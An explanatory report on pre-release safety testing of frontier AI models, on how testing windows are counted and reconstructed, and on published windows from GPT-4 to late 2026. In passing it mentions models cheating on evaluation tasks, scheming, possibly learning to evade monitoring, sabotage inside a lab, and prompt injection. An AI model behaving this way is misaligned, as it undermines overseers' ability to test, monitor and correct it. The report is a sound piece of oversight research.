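# Shrinking pre-deployment testing time as a warning sign at AI labs

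## How frontier models are tested before release and what "testing time" can mean

Pre-deployment testing is the safety and capability testing that an AI developer carries out, sometimes with outside help, before releasing a model to the public. The term is mostly used for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or working around restrictions. The developer largely decides how long testing lasts. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time from months to days. Some observers treat the length of testing as an early sign of whether a developer is putting release schedules ahead of safety.

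Testing has no clear start or end date, so several different figures for a single release's testing time can all be accurate.

### From training to release

Broadly, developers train a model on a very large body of text and other data, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Along the way, they save copies of the model called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Checkpoints saved weeks apart may differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do, so a test result holds for the checkpoint tested and only loosely for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also prepare "helpful-only" versions, which answer requests that the public model would refuse. Testers use them to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

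The developer's own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Some tests are automated sets of questions and programming tasks. In red-teaming, experts attack the model or try to get something dangerous out of it. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

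A poor score on any of these can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation means ruling out the second explanation. Testers rewrite their prompts, give the model tools and more computing time, or tune it on examples until the score reflects what the model can do.

Outside groups often start testing a model while the developer is still finishing it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4. Some outsiders run their own tests, while specialists such as biologists try realistic tasks from their field and score how useful the model was. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating its experiments, which needed infrastructure that few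 groups outside the large labs have. That review took several weeks, and whether those weeks count as "testing" depends on the definition.

Meanwhile, the developer adds safeguards. These include training the model to refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. The public gets the model plus its safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and differ only in what their safeguards block. Safeguards can also change shortly before release. Before launching GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in the model's safeguards and confirmed the fix through its own red-teaming. According to Transformer's critical article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, could not properly test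 the final configuration.

The lab then has to decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or offer it to fewer people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives some dates for one such decision. Early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which checks for behaviour at odds with the company's intentions, before letting its own staff and systems use the model. This internal use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The system card is dated 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

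A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Outsiders look first in system cards for testing dates, though developers may not include them.

### Who the outside evaluators are

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. METR, a research organisation, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, and Irregular tests for hacking ability. Several governments also have evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had by November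 2026 become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence.

METR's best-known measurement illustrates the work involved in an evaluation. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI agent attempts a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve of success against estimated task length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR used 170 tasks and arrived at about 2 hours 40 minutes. Staff also had to spend time checking whether the figure was fair, work that isn't visible in the final number. An automated monitor flagged 27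 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people reviewed them, judged 14 to be real cheating, and marked those as failures. METR also ran the model with OpenAI's own Codex software in place of METR's to see whether it would perform better, but it appeared to do considerably worse.

Most of the work depends on voluntary agreement. Apollo Research (2026) says several companies have voluntarily given pre-deployment access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR evaluated without the companies' involvement.

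The American government's tests are voluntary too. The Trump administration finalized the details of a set of hacking tests in August 2026, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

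The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time is often much shorter in practice.

Developers give outside testers access voluntarily, so they set most of the terms. OpenAI requires its outside testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them regardless of their results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept model access and free usage. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended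 on non-public information. METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. The developer also chooses when access begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment, found that outsiders had rarely received access to a model more than a few weeks before launch.

### Four ways to count the days

In a hypothetical but plausible release, an evaluator gets its first checkpoint on 1 June and the developer releases the model on 1 July. The evaluator spends a week waiting for working accounts. It tests for nine days, from 8 to 16 June, then stops because the developer has resumed training. The final checkpoint arrives on 24 June with its safeguards in place. The evaluator tests it from 24 to 26 June and sends its results on the evening of the 26th.

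| Measure | What it counts | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | Calendar days from a tester's first access to the public release | 30 |
| Active testing time | Days on which the tester was running and analysing tests | 12 |
| Time on the released version | Days of active testing on the version that the public gets | 3 |
| Decision time | Days between delivery of the results and release, when the results could still change the decision | 5 |

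The developer's press office could honestly say that the model had 30 days of external testing, while the evaluator could honestly say 12 days and a critic 3.

METR's dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how these measures can differ in practice. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the newer one was final. A day later, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published its public report on 19 November, the day the model was released. The testing window, from the first checkpoint to release, was 15 days, and METR described the evaluation as taking place "over two weeks". Yet the published results, except those on the early checkpoint, date from after the bug notice, which came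 only two days before the preliminary report. Decision time, counted from the preliminary report, was five days.

The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles published access times and warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation. Each tester also has its own access window, so one release may have half a dozen. Time since first access hardly works as a measure for the developer's own staff, because they have had the model since training began.

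A longer testing window is not always better. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix what breaks and repeat runs until the statistics are sound, whereas in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. But they also note that a model may change a good deal during 20 business days, so evaluators who start early may test something rather different from what the developer releases. Their comparison assumes constant staffing, so more days mean more expert hours. That may not hold in an actual evaluation, and the number of days doesn't show how many people worked on it.

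### Why outsiders watch the number

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm it warns of. Economists watch building permits because they tend to fall before construction jobs do. Accidents are poor warnings because the lapse that allowed one may be months old by the time anyone hears of it.

Testing time looks like a possible warning sign because so much testing happens late in development. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, perhaps because a rival has just released something, the lost days have to come out of the remaining work, much of which is testing. By this reasoning, schedule pressure should shorten testing well before it hurts anyone. Developers or evaluators also sometimes publish how long testing took, while other signs of a weakening safety culture, such as whether managers listen to bad news, are harder for outsiders to measure.

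The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies in a survey for the longest continuous pre-deployment access they had given any external evaluator, with options from under one week to over five weeks. The answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". In November 2025 it used external testing as one of its indicators and recorded one company's longest access as more than two weeks and at most three. These figures cover only the longest period of access and leave out how many days the evaluator worked and on which version.

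People who track testing time disagree about whether it has fallen on a like-for-like basis, since many evaluations have no published duration. If it has, labs may have cut it under commercial pressure, or automated tests and smaller steps between models may have made the extra days unnecessary. It is also unclear whether outsiders could tell these two explanations apart.

People also disagree about whether shorter tests miss more, and whether time is what testers most lack. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR was more concerned that training might be teaching models to evade monitoring. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether this is happening, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

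Others doubt that testing time should be measured only up to public release. Staff may have been using a model for weeks by then, and UK AISI has argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life. It is also unclear whether a fixed minimum number of days would make releases safer or only delay them, and how easily developers who know that outsiders are counting the days could extend the period without doing more testing.

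## How to reconstruct a testing window from public documents

Developers seldom publish the length of a testing window as a single figure. An outsider usually has to work it out from dates in a launch announcement, a system card and an evaluator's report. Most mistakes come from picking the wrong date or guessing a missing one.

### The procedure

1. Fix the release date. This is the day on which the public could first use the model, and it often differs from the dates on the documents. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* puts the report on Claude 3.7 at 4 April 2025, though Anthropic had released the model in February. Lists can also disagree. METR dates its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 26 June 2026, while the index in Free Systems' *Model Cards* puts the model in July. Anyone counting days has to find out why before going further.

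2. Find the first access date for each tester. Recruitment doesn't count. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the launch, but that only sets a ceiling on how long any of them had the model. Access can also arrive in pieces. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 4 November 2025, got a version with visible reasoning a day later, and waited until 10 November for OpenAI's answers to its most critical questions about the model. The testing window runs from the earliest of these dates, but the later ones are worth noting, because some of the work depended on them.

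3. Identify the checkpoint. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* is a good model here. OpenAI names a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, explains that the launched one had small additional improvements, and states that red-teaming and two studies of persuasion used the near-final version while everything else used the final one. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the evaluator explains that it had several checkpoints and gives results for the "representative launch candidate". If a tester only ever had an earlier checkpoint, its time on the released version is zero, however long the window.

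4. Find when testing ended and when the results reached the developer. Preliminary results count as delivered if the developer could still act on them. The publication date of an evaluator's report is no guide, since many evaluators publish on release day.

5. Convert to business days. The European code of practice uses them, and weekends distort short periods badly. A workable convention is to count the day of first access and leave out the day of release. It also helps to state whose holidays apply. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to miclchen. Those eight calendar days hold six business days in the United States but only four in England, because Easter fell among them.

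6. Record a range when a date is vague. "Early March" can become 1 to 10 March. Google DeepMind's phrase for outside access to Gemini 1.5 Pro, "a number of weeks", supports a minimum of two weeks and no maximum at all. The range should survive the subtraction. A midpoint looks more precise than the evidence is.

7. Mark undisclosed windows as missing. A zero means that the tester had no access before release, which is a finding in itself. Suppose a developer publishes windows of 28 and 15 days for two models and nothing for its next two. The average of the known windows is 21.5 days. With zeros in the gaps it drops to under 11, and testing seems to have collapsed when only disclosure has.

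### What each kind of source can show

An evaluator's report is the best source for the dates of its own testing. Few other public documents are as exact as METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But an evaluator usually knows little about the developer's internal testing or when other evaluators started, and it may need permission to publish. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review of METR's report covered confidential information and not the conclusions. A developer could regard its schedule as confidential, so this understanding protects the conclusions better than the dates. SecureBio has sometimes published independently of the developer, as it did for GPT-5.5.

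System cards are more useful for information on checkpoints and the range of testing, because the developer knows every group that took part. They are less useful on timing, because the developer chooses which dates to include and often describes an outside group's work in its own words. If a card and an evaluator disagree about how long the evaluator worked, the evaluator's figure is more reliable, but the record should include both.

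Court filings could settle questions that neither source can. Exhibits may include dated internal emails never meant for publication, and witnesses testify under oath. But filings cover only what is relevant to the dispute, and they often appear years later with passages blacked out. A complaint also gives only one side's allegations. Filings are useful when they exist, but they can't provide a regular series of testing times.

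Press accounts are often the only way to learn a company's internal schedule. A reporter can learn from staff that managers fixed a launch date before testing began, which a system card is unlikely to mention. But when an unnamed employee says that testers had "days", the reader seldom learns which tests the employee meant, which checkpoint was tested, or when the count started. Such an account can establish that some period of testing was short, but it rarely gives the start and end dates needed to calculate the length of the testing window.

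Compilations rank below all of these sources and are best used for finding other documents. miclchen built the 2026 list of access times with research by Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to go to the originals. Its quotations about GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and from the o3 system card, match the source documents. However, the list puts different measures side by side. For GPT-4.5, it gives seven days of access to a checkpoint. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives the single week in which METR did most of its work, and for Claude Opus 4.6, three working days at UK AISI. All three figures are useful, but averaging them would mix access with active testing and calendar days with working days.

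### GPT-5: a window with three dates

GPT-5 is the easiest recent case to reconstruct because the three dates that matter are public. According to miclchen, who draws on METR's report, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) confirms that the evaluation took place before deployment but gives no access dates.

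The testing window is 28 days. METR had the model for 22 of those days before it delivered preliminary results, which fits its description of three weeks' work. That leaves six days to make a decision.

The full window was 20 business days, with 16 before the preliminary results and 4 after. GPT-5 would therefore meet the European code's 20 business days if testing time is counted up to the release, but would fall four days short if it is counted only up to the preliminary results. It is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. That doesn't change the window as defined, but it does affect whether METR could have followed up on anything it found.

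These dates cover only METR's testing. Microsoft's red team, which is not independent because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, also tested GPT-5 for several weeks across multiple checkpoints. A separate team had two weeks to test for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model. These periods may well have overlapped, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

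### o3: fifteen days or three weeks

OpenAI and the evaluator METR give different figures for how long METR spent evaluating o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it did the work over "only three weeks".

OpenAI's 15 days match METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted only working days. But OpenAI doesn't specify working days, and "spanned" more naturally suggests consecutive ones. Fifteen consecutive days include only 10 or 11 working days, which would put OpenAI's figure about a week below METR's. The two organisations may also have started counting at different points, such as first access and the first test run.

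The two statements don't show which of these explanations is correct, so the right entry is a range of 15 to 21 calendar days, or 10 to 15 business days, of active testing. Neither figure comes with a start date, so the testing window is at least 15 days and could be longer. Decision time is unknown, because METR published its report on the day of release and OpenAI may have seen the results a week earlier or the night before.

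The checkpoint each assessor tested also matters. OpenAI wrote that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it described METR's evaluation as covering "earlier checkpoints". A reader who saw only the general statement might assume METR's published results applied to the released version.

### GPT-4o: a card that runs past the release

OpenAI launched the text version of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which mainly concerns the model's voice features, came out on 8 August. According to the card, more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to successive versions from early March to late June. That period lasted well over three months, but around six weeks of it fell after the May launch. If "early March" means 1 to 10 March, the testing window before the text version launched was 64 to 73 days.

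Even this overstates the amount of testing. The red-teamers worked in four phases, with 10 people in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. OpenAI gives no dates for the phases, so outsiders can't tell how many testers had started by 13 May. Only the last phase focused on final candidate models, and its testers used the voice mode in the iPhone app.

In a 2024 press report, Verma and colleagues described one week of testing. That need not contradict the card, because red-teaming was only part of the work. Throughout development, OpenAI also ran tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large-scale hacking, with "a final sweep before model launch". A one-week sweep could fit inside ten weeks of red-teaming, but the week can't be confirmed from the card because OpenAI doesn't date the sweep.

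The GPT-4o card also has a section on assessments by METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI states there that it worked with both groups after deploying the text version, so their pre-deployment testing of that release under this arrangement lasted zero days. A hurried reader could mistake the section for a record of pre-deployment testing.

| | GPT-5, METR | o3, METR | GPT-4o text version, red-teamers |
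|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 10 July 2025 | Missing | 1–10 March 2024 |
| Release | 7 August 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 13 May 2024 |
| Testing window | 28 days | At least 15 days | 64–73 days |
| Window in business days | 20 | At least 10 | 45–51 |
| Active testing time | About three weeks | 15–21 days | Missing |
| Decision time | 6 days | Missing | Missing |

The GPT-4o column describes a rolling programme of red-teamers, while the other two describe one evaluator. The table's top rows therefore don't show that testing got shorter after GPT-4o, though they appear to.

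### The STREAM criterion on time to consider results

Decision time is the hardest of these figures to recover, but under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers should publish something close to it. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and one concerns how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before deployment.

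A developer earns half a point if it makes some statement about how long its safety teams, or whichever group matters most, had to interpret the results and pass on their view. It earns the full point if it gives a rough number, which can be a date range, a count of days or an amount of full-time work. Otherwise, it earns nothing. OpenAI's sentence in the GPT-4o card that its Safety Advisory Group recommended a risk rating after reviewing the results would score nothing by itself, because it gives no length of time.

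McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of an answer that would earn full credit. Testing finishes by 23 December. The evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, then reports its recommendation to the company's leaders, and the model is released publicly on 25 January. From this three-sentence example, a reader can work out that there were 33 days between the end of testing and release, including two weeks of discussion and ten days in which leaders could act on the recommendation. Decision time, as this report uses the term, would be 33 days if the team received the results as soon as testing finished. By STREAM's own measure, it would be two weeks.

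Developers earn points for disclosing how much time their team had, however short it was, so one that reported three hours would earn full credit. McCaslin and colleagues write that allowing only hours or days signals a hurried approach to risk, and they cite press reports that this has happened. But they left that judgement out of the scoring, so a high score doesn't mean that the team had much time.

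At least one published paper has scored reports against the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) covers the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reporting separately before all three authors met to settle disagreements, and the companies' safety teams were invited to object. At least one report earned partial credit or better on each of 16 criteria, and none earned any credit on the other seven. The paper singles out missing example questions, thin accounts of elicitation, and the lack of any statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Each report's grade on the time criterion appears in a chart and accompanying files, but the text draws no finding from these grades. All three reports came out before the standard did, so a low grade would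 show what developers thought worth mentioning in spring 2025, not that they had refused a request.

### When the missing windows differ from the known ones

Many releases have no published testing dates, so readers can't reconstruct their testing windows. Free Systems indexes 28 system cards from nine developers, and nine of the cards are for models dated April 2026 or earlier. miclchen's list, which ends with GPT-5.5 that month, gives a testing duration for three of those nine models: o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the other six may have dates that the list missed. Evaluators' own lists can also be incomplete. METR's progress report mentions evaluations of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for any of them.

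Disclosed testing windows are probably longer than typical ones, because a developer has good reason to publish a long window and little reason to publish a short one. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when, as is likely here, the chance of a value going unrecorded depends on the value itself. If the gaps were random, the disclosed windows would be a small but fair sample.

On the other hand, the disclosed windows could be shorter than typical, because evaluators may disclose their testing time mainly when they are rushed. Evaluators bring up time when they want readers to treat a result cautiously, which is presumably why METR put "only" before "three weeks". Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Nobody has measured which bias is stronger, so the net direction is unknown.

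GPT-5 is the release with the clearest dates, but it was unusual by its tester's own account, so it is a risky guide to other releases. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She said this access, along with better methods, made the evaluation more meaningful than those METR had managed on past models.

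Changes in disclosure can make testing windows appear to shrink when they haven't. If evaluators began publishing exact dates for rushed jobs in 2025, having previously left them out, the average disclosed window would fall even though actual practice stayed the same. Comparing one evaluator's work for one developer over several years reduces this problem because disclosure habits are more likely to stay constant, but the result applies only to that pair.

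Another option is to calculate how much the gaps in the record could change the result. All three models with published durations had an outside evaluator whose active testing took fewer than 20 business days. METR took 10 to 15 on o3 and 16 on GPT-5, and SecureBio took 6 on GPT-5.5. Across all nine models on the index up to April 2026, the share could be anywhere from three of nine, if every undisclosed evaluation took at least 20 business days, to all nine.

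## Testing windows from GPT-4 to late 2026

Most published figures for outside testing since September 2024 lie between three working days and four weeks. The figure for GPT-4 is far longer, at seven months, but it is an upper limit, and nobody has published the actual window. The later figures don't fall steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew until August 2025 and then shrank, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models stayed near a week and then dropped.

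### The record

Most of the table's entries up to April 2026 come from quotations in miclchen's list, with the days recounted so that every testing window ends at the model's release. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from Charnock and colleagues. Later entries come from OpenAI and Anthropic system cards, reports by the evaluators METR and SecureBio, and news reporting by Quartz (2026) and ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

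"Missing" means the source in the last column gives no figure. "At least" means testing may have started earlier than the source shows. Some sources give the date testing ended but not the date results were delivered, so the decision time listed for those is the maximum possible.

| Model | Release | Tester | Testing window | Active testing time | Decision time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
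| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's outside experts | At most 225 days | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Google DeepMind's outside testers | Unclear | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
| GPT-4o (text) | 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's outside red-teamers | 64–73 days | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | Up to 12 days | Up to 3 days | miclchen |
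| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | Up to 6 days | Up to 3 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Missing | About a week | Missing | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | At least 7 days | Up to 7 days | Missing | miclchen |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | METR | At least 15 days | 15–21 days | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | About a week | Missing | Missing | Charnock and colleagues |
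| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | About three weeks | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Up to 7 days | Missing | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Up to two weeks | 5 days | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days | Up to 4 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | At least a week | At least 2–3 days | Missing | miclchen |
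| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Missing | 3 working days | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | At least a week | Missing | Missing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Under 12 days | No formal assessment | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April 2026 | SecureBio | 21–28 days | 8 days | Up to 21 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | US government, UK AISI and others | Missing | "Thousands of hours" | Missing | Quartz |
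| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited) | METR | Missing | Missing | Missing | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited) | SecureBio | Missing | Missing | Missing | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | At least 10 business days | Up to 10 business days | Missing | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | 0 | 0 | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | About September 2026 | UK AISI | Missing | Missing | Missing | ITPro |

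The table has no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 3, Gemini 4, or any model from xAI or Meta. Their absence is not evidence that the developers withheld their testing dates. METR also lists a report on Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 and written in partnership with Anthropic, but the list gives no testing dates.

### Entries that change on a recount

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI probably released the model between 23 and 30 April, since it came out that month and its system card cites a source that the company consulted on 23 April. The testing window, counted from the start of testing to release, was therefore probably 21 to 28 days. Counting only the eight days of testing would make it look like one of the shortest windows of 2026. If SecureBio sent its results as soon as it finished, OpenAI had two to three weeks to act on them, the longest decision time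 in the table. However, SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model, so strictly it had no time with the released version. It planned to run the tests again on that version.

The eight-day figure for UK AISI's work on Claude Opus 4.5 also refers to testing time. Testing began on 13 November 2025, 11 days before the release. The eight days must be calendar days, or close to it, because eight working days from that Thursday would have ended on launch day.

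Charnock and colleagues write in one place that outside evaluators had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week. UK AISI got access on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. That is seven calendar days but only five working days, so both descriptions could be fair.

Two of the entries may not belong in a record of pre-deployment testing. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet weeks after the release, and the sentence miclchen quotes about METR's single week of work doesn't place that week before the launch. Google DeepMind gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and miclchen dates the model's release to the same month. Unless the checkpoint came from the first days of February, some of those weeks must have fallen after the release.

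GPT-5.6 Sol has two release dates, which explains why METR dates it to June 2026 and Free Systems' index to July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, requested by the US government, began on 26 June. General release was to follow "in the coming weeks", and OpenAI kept testing in the meantime. SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards after the limited release and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. That work is post-release testing if the release date is 26 June, but it could be called pre-deployment testing if the date is that of general release, which would also make every evaluator's window several weeks longer.

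In several mid-2026 disclosures, labs measured testing in hours. Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking them, Quartz reported. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and that another, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards.

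Hours are arguably a better measure of effort than calendar days. But 74 hours could be nine working days for one person or two days for a team of five, so these figures can't be converted to days and compared with the earlier ones. A reader who tracks only days will see less testing in 2026 partly because developers have started reporting it in other units.

### METR at OpenAI

METR's work for OpenAI is the longest series of dated tests by one tester for one developer. Between getting access and finishing its tests or sending preliminary results, METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, at least 15 with o3, 22 with GPT-5 and 10 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The testing windows followed a similar path, rising from 9 days for o1-preview to 28 for GPT-5, then falling to 15. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues also noted longer time frames in recent evaluations, but complained that evaluators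 still get days rather than weeks.

The rise depends on when the count starts. OpenAI released o1-mini and the larger o1-preview on the same day, but METR had access to o1-mini from 28 August 2024, six days before it got o1-preview. Counted from then, METR had 15 days to test the o1 release, the same as it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 14 months later. On this count, METR's time with OpenAI's models hardly changed between the start and end of the series, and the GPT-5 evaluation in the middle was unusually long.

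The testing times for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are also not quite comparable, because the second assessment was narrower. METR had about half as much time for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it treated the model as a modest improvement on GPT-5 and mainly asked whether its earlier conclusions still held. It also left out most of the question of whether a model might sabotage work inside the lab, which it had examined for GPT-5, because a convincing answer might need much deeper engagement with the developer. METR's report doesn't make clear whether the shorter time led to the narrower assessment or the reverse.

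Meanwhile, the versions METR tested became closer to the ones OpenAI released. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and, according to OpenAI, earlier checkpoints of o3. It received what turned out to be the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the fourth day of testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version with its refusals removed, and the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator might well prefer ten days with all of that to three weeks with an early checkpoint, but counting only the days would make the change look like a loss.

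The series of METR's testing times at OpenAI stops after November 2025. METR lists no further report on an OpenAI model until GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, and that report describes METR's access in some detail but gives no dates for it. GPT-5.5 came out in between. Its system card lists outside evaluators including SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo, CAISI and UK AISI, but gives dates only for SecureBio's work. It is therefore unknown whether METR's testing time at OpenAI kept shrinking, recovered or stayed at about two weeks.

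### UK AISI and METR at Anthropic

UK AISI had at most five working days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, about six for Opus 4.5, three for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. On its face, this is the clearest decline in the record.

CAISI tested both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so its testing time is a useful check on the drop between them. miclchen quotes Anthropic as giving CAISI a one-week window for each model. If Anthropic had shortened the whole schedule for Opus 4.6, CAISI's window would probably have shrunk too. The comparison is loose because CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red-teaming, and there is no matching figure for Opus 4.6.

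Apollo had Opus 4.6 for longer than either government body did, but produced less. It received a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on the Monday, eight working days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It decided against a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. The 12 days from first checkpoint to launch still look better in a table of testing windows than the seven days UK AISI had with Sonnet 4.5.

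The period between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos 5.1 in September is harder to interpret. According to ITPro, Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model for which UK AISI was left out of pre-release testing, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* also reported the exclusion. ITPro adds that the institute had access to Mythos 5 at its launch in April, presumably meaning Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 came out in June. If ITPro is right that this was the first exclusion, UK AISI also tested Mythos 5 and Opus 5 before release. Anthropic dated the Opus 5 system card 24 July.

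No published number of days has been found for any of these three releases. A line from three days to zero therefore skips at least three releases for which the institute might have had two days or twenty. The zero also means that the institute got no access, which is a separate issue from how long it had when it did get access.

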